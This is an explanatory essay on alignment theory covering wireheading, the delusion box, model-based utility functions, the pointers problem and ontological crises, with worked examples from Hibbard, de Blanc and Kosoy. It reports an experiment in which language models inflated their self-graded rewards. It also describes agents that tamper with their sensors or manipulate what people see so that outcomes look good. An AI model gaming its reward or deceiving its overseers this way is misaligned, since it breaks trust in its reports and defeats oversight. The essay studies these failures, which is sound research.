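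There is some experimental evidence that training can produce a simple version of this. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) trained two small language models to do sums, judge whether film reviews were favourable, and summarise news. In one condition, the model's grade for its own answer was its reward. On summaries, Llama-3.1-8B's reward rose to about 0.95 while its measured quality stayed at about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 when it was trained with an outside grader. In a third condition, the model graded itself but the grade did not affect its reward. It still overrated its summaries by about 0.55 on a scale of 0 to 1, compared with 0.92 when the grade was the reward, so the reward accounts for only part of the inflation. The other model, Mistral-7B, inflated its grades on sums but still got about three quarters of them right. Writing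 down a high number is the easiest form of tampering, and training could reinforce it without any planning by the model. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a writable reward signal is a hazard, but it is little evidence of whether a capable planner would seek out a delusion box.

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, argues that agents built to maximise reward will often pursue goals that conflict with people's. One alternative he describes is an observation-utility maximiser, which applies its own utility function to each predicted record of actions and observations. It has no reward signal to seize, and it has the usual reason to protect its utility function from changes. Dewey also defines "value learners", which hold a pool of possible utility functions and learn from evidence how much weight to give each. Their designers have to specify only what counts as evidence.

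Moving the function inside the agent protects the function better than it protects the function's input. A forged image of John Smith can match a genuine one pixel for pixel, but the record also contains the agent's actions, so a function of the whole record could in principle detect the forgery. Everitt and colleagues show what this might involve in a grid world where an agent earns reward for the diamonds it sees in a goal area. The agent can stick pictures of diamonds on its lens by visiting a certain square. A function that gives reward only if the agent steps up once, goes right and then stops would prevent this, because that route moves a real diamond into the goal area. But anyone who knows the correct route could program the agent to follow it, so a useful function has to recognise success by routes that nobody has listed.

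### Scoring what the world model infers

Hibbard's alternative starts from how he thinks about his dogs. He cannot see them as he writes, but he is content because he believes they are resting in the kitchen and are reasonably happy. He bases this judgement on a mental model that he built from observations. If he watches a film, he sees and hears things that are not happening, but he does not revise his view of the dogs because he knows it is a film.

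He builds an agent that works the same way in two steps. Let h be the history of the agent's actions and observations so far. The agent first looks for the program q0 that best explains that history:

q0 = the q that maximises P(h | q) × 2^(−|q|)

Here P(h | q) is the probability that program q would produce those observations in response to those actions, and |q| is the program's length in bits. Suppose a program produces a 1 with probability 0.8 and a 0 with probability 0.2, whatever the agent does. It gives the observations 1, 0, 1 a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. The other factor gives more weight to short programs, which are more likely to generalise. A program that is ten bits longer than another scores higher only if it makes the history more than 1,024 times as probable.

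AIXI averages over every program that fits its history, which no computer can do, while Hibbard's agent keeps only the most probable one. No known algorithm is guaranteed to find that program, but an agent can search a limited set, and practical methods exist for learning simpler kinds of model. Because the agent keeps only one program, every other program has no effect on the utility, even if it is almost as probable.

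In the second step, the agent computes the utility of the history from the states inside q0:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q0) × u(h, z)

Each z is one possible history of the model's internal states, including its latent variables. The sum averages the scores of these histories, weighting each by its probability given what the agent has done and seen. When the goal depends on a single yes-or-no variable, such as whether John Smith is healthy, only two terms remain, and the utility is the probability that he is healthy.

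Formally, u(h) is still a function of the agent's record, and the extension of AIXI by Wyeth and Hutter is general enough to include it. But the world model now determines what the record implies. In the example of the robot with its photograph, a model that has learned how cameras work predicts that the covered lens will show the photograph whether John is well or ill. The image is therefore no evidence about his health, and the agent's estimate of it does not change.

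Covering the lens can also lower the robot's expected utility. Suppose John has one of two equally likely infections, each curable by a different drug, and a test result on a screen shows which one he has. A robot that can read the screen gives the right drug and has an expected utility of 1, but a robot that has covered its lens has to guess, so its expected utility is 0.5.

### Why Hibbard's agent keeps watching

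Hibbard proves a result of this kind for a very small world with three variables, s, r and v, each true or false. At every step, v takes r's previous value and r takes s's previous value. The new s is true if exactly one of the old r and v was true, but with probability 0.01 this result is flipped. Between flips, the variables usually repeat a cycle of seven configurations.

The agent sees s and v but never r. It also has a switch, the delusion box, that replaces both observations with values it chooses. At each step it states whether r is true or false, scoring 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Nothing it does affects the three variables.

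The designers cannot mention the variable r in the utility function, because the agent has not yet built a model that contains it. Instead they describe it as "the environment variable that is not observed". For a long initial period, the agent follows a separate training function that makes it learn about its surroundings, and then it switches to the real goal.

The observations contain enough evidence to infer the hidden variable. The two observed true-or-false values have only four combinations, too few to distinguish every position in a cycle of seven. When the agent turns the switch on for a few steps and off again, the cycle usually resumes where it would have been without the interruption, so the position must be stored somewhere other than the observations. Hibbard wrote a program to test 1,458 candidates for the shortest possible rules. Only two reproduced the cycle, and both were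 forms of the true rules. The resulting model has exactly one unobserved variable, which matches the description, so the utility function now has a definite meaning.

If the model gives a probability p that the hidden variable is true, the agent's best guess scores p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. The agent therefore does best when p is near 0 or 1, which requires fresh observations. Hibbard's Proposition 3 states that this agent will never turn on the switch once it has the correct model and the real goal.

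In a later book, Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, puts the agent's accuracy at 0.99 if it watches and 0.5 if it blinds itself. His rules imply a score of about 1 for watching, because r is a copy of the s that the agent saw one step earlier. They also imply that blindness does its damage slowly, although Hibbard does not work out the rate. The following calculation is an illustration added to his example. A single accident in s reverses the hidden variable at four of every seven later steps. After 70 blind steps, 40 of the 70 chances for an accident therefore matter to its present value. The agent's guess is right if an even number of those 40 accidents happened, which has probability

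(1 + 0.98^40) / 2 ≈ 0.72

By the same method, the agent is right 99% of the time after one blind step, and 96% after seven. After 700, it is about as accurate as a coin toss.

Hibbard's second example lets us directly compare the two kinds of input. The agent now has to predict a variable that it can see, which holds its value for four steps and then takes a random one. An agent that watches can predict three steps in every four and has to guess the fourth, so it averages 0.875. With the switch on, it can't see the variable and averages 0.5. If the designers had instead defined success as matching the *observation*, the agent could turn on the switch, make every observation agree with its last prediction, and score 1 every time. The agent blinds itself only under this second definition, although the world and the available actions are the same under both.

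### What the approach depends on

In these examples, observation is useful because the world is partly random. Hibbard acknowledges that in a deterministic world, an agent with an accurate model could predict everything and would place no extra value on further observation. It would then have no reason either to prefer the delusion box or to avoid it. He replies in his book that our universe is fundamentally random and no agent will ever predict it perfectly. That seems a fair answer, since a real agent's ignorance would keep observation useful even if physics were deterministic. The incentive to observe can still be weak. In the three-variable world, one step without observation lowers utility by only about 0.01, so an agent with some other use for that step might go without observing.

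Hibbard offers two examples and says he has not proved the result for a broad class of agents. Everitt and colleagues examine the idea more generally and conclude that it can remove the incentive to tamper with observations under certain conditions. The utility function has to interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, or the agent can score well by reaching a belief state that the function misinterprets. The beliefs also have to contain the relevant facts. A model that learns only to predict observations doesn't need to represent something that will never affect them, so a harm that leaves no trace could be missing from the model and therefore from the score.

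An agent might also try to replace its utility function with one that a delusion box could satisfy. Hibbard proves that his agent will not do this, because it evaluates the replacement with its current utility function. The proof assumes that the agent changes itself only when the change is a strict improvement, and that the environment cannot read or alter the agent's program. Ring and Orseau drop the second assumption in their work on survival, and it is not guaranteed for a program running on a physical computer.

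When a utility function is computed from the world model, mistakes in the model carry over into the score. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2013) gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol on the table for a hair dryer and shoots himself while trying to dry his hair. Hibbard regards such failures as much simpler than wireheading. They can happen to an agent with any goal, but an agent with a model-based utility function also uses the faulty model to judge how well things have gone.

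Designers need some knowledge of the world before they can write a model-based utility function. In the first of Hibbard's three cases, chess, they know everything, and in the second, the physical world, they know enough to write descriptions. In the third they know nothing, so they cannot write such a function. Hibbard argues that a reward would not avoid the problem, because knowing that a signal from the environment accurately indicates what the agent should do is already knowing a great deal. Defining a goal over observations is no easier, because designers who know nothing about the environment cannot tell which observations would be good.

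In the physical world, the approach depends on matching the descriptions to structures in the learned model. Hibbard allows the descriptions to include text, images, sounds, tables of numbers and mathematics. He assumes that the utility function comes with algorithms that do the matching, and he refers to research on recognising people and objects, but he doesn't say how the algorithms would work. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps learning in case a match appears later. In the three-variable world, the description works because exactly one variable is hidden. It would be ambiguous with two hidden variables, and a model of the physical world would have a vast number of them.

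A wrong match can also bring back the delusion box problem, because a learned model represents the agent's own sensors as well as the things they detect. In Hibbard's second example, the visible variable and the observation of it are always equal while the switch is off. The agent would not have learned that they can differ if it hadn't tried the switch during training. If the algorithm matched the goal to the observation, the agent would still blind itself despite having a model-based utility function.

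## Why is it hard to name things in a world model that has not been learned yet?

Hibbard doesn't say how an algorithm would match "John Smith" and "healthy" to structures in a learned model. A programmer might wonder why anyone needs such an algorithm, since programs refer to things all the time. The answer is an argument in four steps:

1. The things people care about are patterns across vast numbers of low-level variables.
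2. A capable agent represents such patterns only after it has learned them.
3. Nobody knows beforehand how the agent will encode them.
4. A utility function written at the start therefore cannot take them as inputs.

### From atoms to an input

John Smith's body contains roughly 7 × 10^27 atoms, and his health depends on their arrangement. No single atom matters to his health, since he replaces many of them whenever he eats or breathes, and an enormous range of arrangements would leave him equally well. Camera images are no simpler. A one-megapixel colour image consists of three million numbers, and the same number in the same place can belong to a healthy John, a sick John or the wallpaper. Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, points out that people had values long before anyone had heard of quantum fields. They care about people, trees and cars, not directly about molecules, even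 if the molecules in principle settle whether a tree is there.

An agent can't start out with these patterns unless someone builds them in, and the physical world contains far too many for that. Before training, a neural network's parameters are usually random numbers, so no part of it stands for John Smith or anyone else. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes (2022) thinks the human brain similarly builds its world model during a lifetime, by finding patterns in sensory input and then patterns among those patterns. The result is a huge unlabeled data structure, probably several gigabytes in size. Designers probably can't avoid the difficulty by building a capable agent without a world model. Theorists have proved that, in environments the agent can observe completely, any agent that does well enough on a sufficiently varied set of simple goals must have learned an accurate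 model of how the environment changes.

A network can store the same knowledge in many ways. In a layer of ten units, each of which passes one number to the next layer, someone could swap the third unit with the seventh, along with all their connections, without changing any prediction. Ten units have 3,628,800 possible orders, and the one that training produces depends on the random numbers it started with. A utility function written before training that read the seventh unit as John's health would be right only by luck. The network may also have no single unit for health. It may spread the information over hundreds of units, or track his infection, his mood and his blood pressure separately and never combine them.

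*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts* (2024) gives two possible reasons to expect less variety in the concepts that minds learn. The world may have basic features that lead almost any kind of mind to the same ontology, or an agent that learns a human language may also acquire its concepts. Trees are a plausible case. Wentworth observes that even an alien with a very different world model could recognise the pattern, because examining one tree gives information about other trees. This is a good reason to expect a capable agent's model to contain something for trees. But to write the function, a programmer also needs to know which numbers inside the model will represent the concept, and Wentworth's point doesn't establish that.

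Suppose the world model will describe each possible future as a list of 4,096 numbers. Before training, a programmer can write a function that adds the numbers up or picks out the largest. To write one that returns 1 when John is healthy, they would have to know which lists represent futures where he is healthy, and that correspondence does not exist until the model is trained.

The argument rules out only a utility function that refers to the concept directly. Designers can still describe the concept and have an algorithm match the description to something in the model once it is learned, as Hibbard proposes. But few concepts are as easy to identify as the one in his example, which is the only hidden variable in a world with three variables.

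### Paperclips and John Smith

In *AGI will have learnt reward models*, Millidge (2022) tests the difficulty on the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI with the seemingly simple goal of making as many paperclips as it can. He argues that designs of this kind assume a "utility oracle", a function that exists from the beginning and can assign a consistent utility to any state of the world, and he then tries to write one.

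The output of a paperclip maximizer's utility function is easy to specify. It is the number of paperclips that exist in the far future, across the whole region of the universe that the AI can affect. The input is harder to specify. If the function takes observations, its designers have to know what a universe full of paperclips would look like through the AI's sensors, and the AI would do best by staring at its paperclips. If the function takes the AI's estimate of the state of the world, the designers have to know how an AI more intelligent than any of them will represent a paperclip. Millidge thinks nobody could get this right in every detail ahead of time, though he admits he can't prove it.

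A more careful definition doesn't help. A manufacturer can specify a paperclip as ten centimetres of steel wire with three bends, but then "steel", "wire" and "bend" need binding too. Similarly, John Smith's doctor might define "healthy" as having no infection and a temperature below 37.5 degrees, but infection is itself latent, and the robot could fake the temperature by cooling the thermometer.

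The name "John Smith" is no easier to locate in a learned model than the adjective "healthy". The model may contain several structures that correspond to him, such as one for his body and one for his medical record. Suppose the record agrees with the body in 99 cases out of 100. An algorithm that looks for "John Smith's health" by comparing examples can then use only one case in a hundred to distinguish the structure the designers meant from the other. If it picks the record, the robot can raise its score by editing the record without improving his health.

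### Complicated values are a separate difficulty

People often say that human values are too complicated to write down, and even a simple value can be hard to express as a utility function. *Ontology identification*, a tutorial for alignment researchers, uses diamonds to isolate this second difficulty. It asks for a program that would turn as much of the physical universe as possible into diamond, and allows it unlimited computing power. The tutorial considers the problem very difficult even though the program doesn't have to weigh diamond against anything else.

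Values can also be complicated when the things they concern are easy to refer to. If you asked a chess programmer for a function that scores games by their beauty, the programmer could refer to every piece and square but still wouldn't know what to write.

Human values as a whole probably pose both difficulties. *Aligning LLM Powered Agents* guesses that a full human utility function would take up at least petabytes (millions of gigabytes), even as the shortest possible program. People would find it almost incomprehensible, however well it was labelled. It would also be unreliable in unfamiliar situations, since people know very little about how future technologies would change society or human desires.

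In *On Goal-Models*, Ngo (2026) doubts that a score is the right form for some goals. Utility functions usually depend on fairly simple features that exist in nearly every possible world, such as the amounts of goods that people consume. An architect with an ideal cathedral in mind cares how the parts fit together, and may be unable to score a cathedral that falls short or to weigh a chance of one flawed cathedral against a chance of another. Ngo suggests representing such a goal as a model of how the world should be, of the same type as a world model, but calls the idea inchoate. A planner would still have to compare the goal model with its world model, so the terms of the two would have to match.

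If the task is narrower, designers have to write down less of what they value and bind fewer concepts to the AI's world model, but they still have to bind the concepts that remain. An AI that only has to count the paperclips in one warehouse still needs to find "paperclip" in its model.

### Sugar and human flourishing

Some goals need no learned concept. Fixed circuitry in an animal can reward it for eating sugar, because receptors on the tongue respond to the molecule regardless of what the animal has learned. An engineer could also wire a sugar sensor to a robot's reward. But nobody can build a sensor for human flourishing, because whether someone is flourishing depends on their friendships, health, prospects and much else that an observer has to infer. A rule that rewards flourishing therefore has to read the learned model, and the engineer writing it doesn't know which part to read.

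The sugar rule is simple because it scores an observation. But artificial sweeteners set off the same receptors as sugar, so the animal can get the reward without eating any sugar.

Byrnes finds the same gap in human social instincts. Suppose his acquaintance Rita makes a remark about politics implying that she thinks he is stupid. Byrnes believes that people have an inborn drive to be liked and admired, which comes from fixed circuits in the hypothalamus or brainstem, and Rita's remark should trigger it. But he learned about Rita, politics and how people imply things during his lifetime, so his genes can't have specified which neurons would represent them. Learning alone doesn't explain the connection either, because the learning process needs a signal that indicates when it has made the right one.

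### The pointers problem

The argument so far has been about the agent's model. Wentworth turns to the model in the designer's head. He treats a person as an ideal maximiser of expected utility, with a world model M made of variables X and the causal links between them. The person chooses the action A that maximises

E[u(X) | do(A), M]

Here E is the probability-weighted average, and do(A) means that the person brings A about, rather than just learning that it has happened. Most of the variables in X are latent. People value things they infer from the photons that hit their eyes, such as other people and trees, rather than the number of photons.

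People also value the real thing over their estimate of it. Someone whose brother disappeared ten years ago may hope that he is living happily. Suppose the probability of this is 0.5 in their model, and they will never find out. A forged letter could raise the probability to 0.9, but it would not help the brother. In the formula, the letter changes the estimate of u but not the input to u.

Now suppose an AI tries to help. Its model, M′, has different variables, Y. To use the person's utility function, the AI needs a function f that computes the brother's happiness from Y, so that it can maximise E[u(f(Y)) | do(A), M′]. The pointers problem is to find f, if it exists, and to say what would make it correct. Anyone who writes an explicit utility function faces the same problem, because "healthy" in the function refers to a latent variable in the writer's model of the world.

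Sometimes nothing in the AI's world model corresponds to what a person values. For example, a person may want ghosts to be happy, and not merely to believe that they are, even though ghosts don't exist. If the AI plans with the person's model, which contains ghosts, it may predict badly. If it plans with its own model, the utility function is missing an input. The AI could treat the ghosts' happiness as a constant, so that it has no effect on any decision, but the utility function doesn't determine whether to use that rule or another.

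An AI's learned model may often have no match for a word people use. Doctors, for example, use "depression" for a group of symptoms that often occur together, but an AI that predicted each symptom separately, from that symptom's causes, might have nothing in its model that matched the word. An f could still exist, since the AI might compute something close to "depression" from the symptoms. But several versions of f might fit the doctors' usage about equally well and disagree about unusual patients.

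The ghost example shows that a match can fail, but not how often. Wentworth expects at least some latent variables, such as those for trees, to correspond to real patterns. He still called the pointers problem the main conceptual barrier to alignment, and said the difficulty lay more in the pointers than in the values.

### Why rankings and choices do not reveal it

If designers can't write the utility function, an AI might learn it by asking people. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank those worlds. In one world, a genocide is taking place in a distant country. Unless the pictures happen to show it, the person will rank that world the same as a similar one without the genocide.

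Suppose the AI shows a person pictures of 100 worlds, ten of which contain a mass killing. The pictures include news reports of the killing in only two of those ten. The person marks those two worlds as bad and the other 98 as fine. The rule "avoid mass killings" fails to match eight of the 100 judgements, because the person missed eight of the killings, while "keep mass killings out of the news" matches them all. An AI that looks for the rule that best fits the judgements will learn the second rule, and more pictures of the same kind will confirm it.

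A person who judges a world from pictures can only say how good it seems from what they can see, so an AI that optimises their judgement has a reason to control what they see. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a similar danger in a planner that searches for futures that look good on camera, because some of those futures look good as a result of the plan tampering with the camera.

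Asking people to rank the AI's possible actions would avoid flattering pictures, but they would then have to predict each action's consequences, and their own world models may be too slow or inaccurate for that. They may also lack the concepts needed to understand an action, as a medieval farmer would if asked to approve a plan for genetic engineering.

Choices reveal even less about some values. Suppose Ann's utility is w₁ times her sister's happiness plus w₂ times the happiness of a stranger in a distant city, and nothing she does affects the stranger. The stranger's term is then the same whatever she chooses, so every value of w₂ predicts the same behaviour. Ann may care about the stranger a great deal, but no record of her choices would show it, however long and accurate.

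### Could physics supply the terms?

Designers already know about atoms, so they could write the goal in terms of atoms before the agent learns anything. Diamond suits this approach because it consists of carbon atoms each bonded to four others. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* describes a hypothetical case in which programmers teach an AI atomic physics during development, so that its world model uses the same terms as their definition.

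Arbital calls the example unrealistic. A gram of diamond contains about 5 × 10^22 atoms, so a practical world model can't track each one. It will use coarser concepts, and someone will have to connect those to the atomic definition. The designers could build the terms in and force the model to use them, but then they would be constructing part of the ontology by hand.

Most human goals cannot practically be stated in the terms of physics. The position of every atom in John Smith's body may well determine whether he is healthy, but nobody can list which arrangements count as healthy. Honesty would be even harder to define this way, because it depends on what a speaker believes and intends. Physics therefore makes reference easier for only a small class of goals, and only while the physics holds. Other goals would need impossibly long definitions.

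### Could the designers write the function later?

Designers could train the world model first, study it, and then write a utility function that refers to what they have found. This avoids the argument as stated, which applies only to functions written at the start. It also weakens Millidge's objection, which rests partly on the difficulty of knowing an AI's representations in advance. But instead of predicting what the model will contain, the designers would have to search it for the right concept, and they might not find it.

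Until the designers can write the utility function, something else has to govern the agent. A model could learn from recorded video, which is safer than letting an agent act without its real goal, but some distinctions appear only when the agent acts, as when Hibbard's agent tried the switch. If the agent keeps learning after the function is written, its model may also come to differ from the one the designers studied. And if a search of the model finds several near matches for "depression", it can't determine which one they meant.

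Millidge considers a compromise in which people write the utility function in human concepts and a separate mapping connects those concepts to the agent's internal states. If developers train the mapping on examples, he regards the result as essentially a slightly more complex learned utility model. That seems right about the risk, because the mapping can go wrong like any trained network. But people could still read and change the utility function itself. For instance, they could see how much weight it gives health relative to money, even if they were unsure which internal states the mapping had connected to "health".

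### How animals manage it

Animals acquire goals that involve learned concepts, so some solution must exist. In Byrnes's simplest example, a gosling fixes on a conspicuous object, normally its mother, between 13 and 16 hours after hatching, and then follows it around. The gosling's genes can't contain a picture of this particular mother.

Byrnes suggests that a crude, inborn image processor reacts to anything that looks roughly like a mother. Whenever it does, it sends a training signal to a second circuit, which learns to respond strongly to whatever the gosling is seeing at that moment. After the critical period the training signals stop, and the second circuit keeps what it has learned. Its output runs along a connection specified by the genes, so other inborn circuits can use it to reward the gosling for staying close. This works without the genes specifying in advance how the gosling's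 brain will represent its mother.

This method binds the goal to the wrong thing if that is what's present when the binding happens. Goslings without a mother imprint on boots and boxes. The crude detector is good enough in the wild because the mother is almost always the one nearby. Byrnes offers the mechanism as a plausible sketch and says that he hasn't read the literature on imprinting deeply.

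He extends the idea to people with what he calls Thought Assessors, learned circuits that predict what the inborn circuits are about to do. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* illustrates this with laughter. An inborn circuit makes a baby laugh when it detects slight danger in a basically safe situation, as in tickling or peekaboo. An assessor learns which patterns in the world model precede the laugh. As the model grows, those patterns come to include social awkwardness and surprise, so jokes could come to trigger the same inborn reaction as tickling.

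Simple signals can also build on one another. Asterisk describes a computer model from 2012 in which an infant starts with an inborn sense of when one object makes another move. The infant labels the mover as a hand, then works out where people are looking by assuming their eyes tend to follow hands.

Some biological evidence fits the theory. The hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem contain a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types, and these are the regions where Byrnes would expect evolution to have put elaborate inborn instructions. The fruit fly's tiny brain has about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of a region that learns associations. But Asterisk describes the theory as far from validated in its details. Byrnes himself accepts that the puzzle might have no solution under his assumptions, which would mean that the brain doesn't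 learn its world model from scratch.

Even if he is right, evolution's solution gives inconsistent results. He notes that the desire for admiration varies a lot between people and seems almost absent in some psychopaths. Millidge is more encouraged by the comparison, because AI developers can choose the architecture and control the training data, whereas evolution had to work through the genome. But a developer who copied the gosling would write only the crude detector that supplies the training signals, and would train a circuit to recognise good outcomes. Reading the detector would not reveal what the AI had come to value, just as reading a gosling's genes would not reveal that it was following a boot.

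## What happens to the goal when the agent's model of the world changes?

Even if the binding succeeds and the utility function refers to the right structure in the world model, the agent may later learn a better model that lacks that structure. The planner then has nothing to pass to the utility function. Researchers call this an ontological crisis. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which is about agents that are part of the world they reason about, describes it as things we value turning out to be missing from "better" models.

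*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the standard example. An agent has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its designers taught it classical physics, so they wrote the goal in terms of how atoms move. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, and its new model may not include them at all. Utility depended on temperature, which depended on the atoms, so the agent can't work out the utility of anything, and it can't plan until something repairs the goal.

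Much smaller changes can cause the same trouble. *Ontology identification* expects that an AI told to make diamonds would find a more efficient way to represent diamond long before it discovered any new physics. A utility function defined in terms of the old representation would then stop working. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016) argues that "ontology identification" covers many problems of differing difficulty, and that one large group involves granularity, or how finely a model divides up the world.

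Designers might try to avoid the crisis by forbidding the agent to change its ontology. *Ontology identification* describes an imaginary version of AIXI that considers only universes made of classical atoms and maximizes the amount of diamond. When this agent sees the results of quantum experiments, it can't conclude that the world is quantum. The simplest explanation left to it is that an enormous computer built from classical atoms is simulating quantum physics and controlling the agent's webcam. The agent then chooses actions for their effect on the diamond outside that computer, in a universe that doesn't exist. Its utility function still returns a number for every outcome, but it is hard to predict what the agent would do to the real world.

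### Translating the goal

De Blanc lets the agent change its model and translates the utility function to match. The designers wrote a function U that scores the states of the old model. He looks for a map φ that says which old state each new state counts as, and gives the new state that old state's score. Mathematicians write the combined function as U∘φ. The map can be uncertain, in which case the score of a new state s is an average over the old states o:

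U∘φ(s) = Σ φ(o | s) × U(o)

De Blanc's models are small, and each has a fixed number of hidden states. When the agent acts, the model moves to another state, with probabilities that depend on the action and the previous state, and then produces an observation. The agent's sensors and possible actions stay the same, so the two models share them. De Blanc requires φ to depend only on the models' structure, not on the names of their states. If the two models have the same structure, φ should match them state for state, and if their structures are nearly the same, it should come close to doing so.

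To find such a map, he also looks for one in the opposite direction, so that each model can simulate the other. To predict what an action does in the new model, one can translate the current state into the old model, use the old model to predict the result, and translate that result back. If the maps are good, the answer will be close to the new model's own prediction. The same test applies with the models swapped, and translated states should also produce the right observations.

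De Blanc measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares an approximate distribution Q with a true one P:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) × log(P(i) / Q(i))

The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical, and it grows when Q gives a low probability to something that P makes likely. Suppose that in the model being simulated, a step leads to a particular state with probability 1. The penalty is 1 bit if the simulation gives that state a probability of 0.5, about 6.6 bits if it gives 0.01, and infinite if it gives 0. De Blanc adds up the penalties for every state and action in both directions, along with those for the observations, and a program adjusts the two maps to make the total as small as it can.

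He suggests that designers could do all this before they switch the agent on. They would write the utility function for one model they understand, and a program would translate it into every other model the agent might adopt.

### Four cells that turn out to be five

De Blanc tried the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can step left or right, and stays where it is if it walks into an end wall. Its sensors indicate whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, which has utility 1, while every other cell has utility 0. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five cells.

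The program started from random maps and improved them in small steps. Different runs got stuck at different answers, and the best of ten produced this φ:

| New cell | Counts as old cell 1 | Old cell 2 | Old cell 3 | Old cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.503 | 0.496 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The old end cells match the new end cells, and the extra cell in the middle counts as roughly half of each old middle cell. If the goal was to stand in a particular old cell, that cell's column gives the scores for the new cells. For the right end, the scores are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, so the agent still walks to the right end, as most people would expect.

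The simulation isn't perfect. In the new model, a step right from the middle cell always leads to cell 4. Making the same prediction through the old model, using de Blanc's two maps, gives cell 4 a probability of only 0.36 and the right end about 0.50. Some error is unavoidable, since four cells can't reproduce every step of a walk through five.

The right end is an easy goal to translate, though, because the same sensor reading picks out exactly one cell in each model. The designers could have avoided translation by writing this goal as a function of observations. A better test is a goal that no single reading can confirm, such as "stand in the third cell". De Blanc doesn't discuss this goal, but under his map the scores become 0, 0, 0.496, 1 and 0, so the agent now prefers the fourth cell and scores the third about half as high.

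Whether that is a mistake depends on why the designers chose the third cell. In the four-cell corridor, it was two steps from the left end and one step from the right. If they wanted the agent beside a power socket two steps from the left end, it should still be in the third cell. If they wanted it one step from a door at the right end, the fourth cell is correct. The utility function is 0, 0, 1, 0 in both cases. A method that uses only this function and the two models must give the same answer in both, so it will be wrong in one.

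The map matches the new fourth cell to the old third because one step right from either cell takes the agent to the right end. A structural translation preserves a state's role in the agent's predictions. It preserves what the designers wanted only if they wanted the state for that role. The designers would also see no sign of an error in the map, since it makes this match with probability 1.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and hopes that others will improve on it. It works only for models with a limited number of states and is too slow for large ones. He also leaves open what to do when someone replaces the agent's sensors or when the two models divide time into steps of different lengths.

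### A loose model that every hypothesis must refine

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, proposes settling the translation before the agent learns anything. The designers write a deliberately vague model of the world and define the utility function on its states. The vague model allows a range of probabilities for each possible change, where an ordinary model gives only one. The agent may then consider any detailed hypothesis that refines the vague model. Such a hypothesis includes a map f from its own states to the vague model's states, and its predictions, translated by f, stay within the allowed ranges. If U is the utility function on the vague model's states, U∘f is the utility function for that hypothesis.

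De Blanc uses the same composition, but here each hypothesis includes its own map, so nobody has to search for one after the agent switches hypotheses. The utility function never becomes undefined, because the agent can't adopt a hypothesis that lacks a map.

In the corridor, designers who care about the door could write a vague model with a left end, a right end, a cell next to the right end, and a stretch of unknown length before that cell. A step right from within the stretch may keep the agent there or bring it to the cell next to the end, and the model leaves the probabilities open. Both corridors refine this model. The cell next to the end is the third cell in the shorter corridor and the fourth in the longer one, so the goal moves to where the designers want it. Designers who care about the socket would write a different vague model, which counts steps from the left. In either case,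 the ambiguity disappears because the designers have written down the feature that mattered to them, which the original list of four numbers left out.

It is hard to decide how vague the model should be. If it requires classical atoms, the problem of the giant computer returns. If it specifies only that John Smith is either healthy or ill and can switch between the two at any time, it is too loose. A hypothesis could then swap the two labels and still satisfy every condition, and no observation would count against it. Kosoy acknowledges that it is unclear what such an agent can be sure of learning when several hypotheses make the same predictions. For John Smith, the designers would need to include enough about fevers, coughs and recovery to rule out the swapped labels, but nothing that later medicine might overturn.

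In *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, Kosoy instead defines utility on states identified by their observable consequences. Two situations count as the same state if no course of action could ever make the agent's observations differ between them. Any model that predicts observations also predicts these consequences, so the utility function applies to every such model and doesn't need to be translated when the agent's model changes.

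This still lets an agent's goal depend on things it isn't looking at. Kosoy imagines a paperclip maker that works metal inside a closed box by pulling levers. Opening a shutter lets it see inside but makes the machinery jerk and ruins the paperclips, so it has to keep the shutter closed most of the time. Its utility can depend on the paperclips in the box because an experiment exists that would reveal them. She proves that every utility function of this kind has an experiment whose average result equals the utility.

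Such a function can't distinguish between situations that no experiment could tell apart. Kosoy argues that an agent couldn't learn to pursue a goal that distinguished between them, because the best action might depend on a fact it could never get evidence about. The more serious problem for designers is that they would have to express "John Smith is healthy" as a claim about the results of experiments, which is hardly easier than expressing it in camera images. She considers starting from a utility function for one familiar model and extending it to all the others, but sees no reason to think that de Blanc's map would satisfy the mathematical conditions, and leaves the question open.

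### Who decides what counts as the same thing?

Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, doubts that anyone should look for a general rule of translation. In a reply to Wentworth's account of the pointers problem, he argued that people have preferences about how to carry a value over into a new model, so nobody should impose an answer from outside.

In a follow-up that shares the title *The Pointers Problem*, Demski turns Wentworth's example of happy ghosts into a more serious case. People try above all to please the ghosts of their ancestors, and they justify honesty, hard work and not murdering their relatives on that basis. When they learn that there are no ghosts, they might keep all their other values and drop the explanation. They might instead drop everything they had justified by it, and keep only pleasures such as beauty and dancing. Or they might try to work out which values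 they would have held anyway. The old and new models are the same in all three cases, so comparing them can't determine which response is right. Demski adds that such people might not trust their own first reaction, and would want help to think it through.

*Ontology identification* makes a similar point with a lower-stakes example. A diamond maker that learns about neutrons has to decide whether carbon-14 counts as carbon, since it forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but is heavier. Similarly, if people redefine "person" in terms of brain regions and mental abilities, the new definition will imply whether chimpanzees matter as people do, even if nobody meant to decide that.

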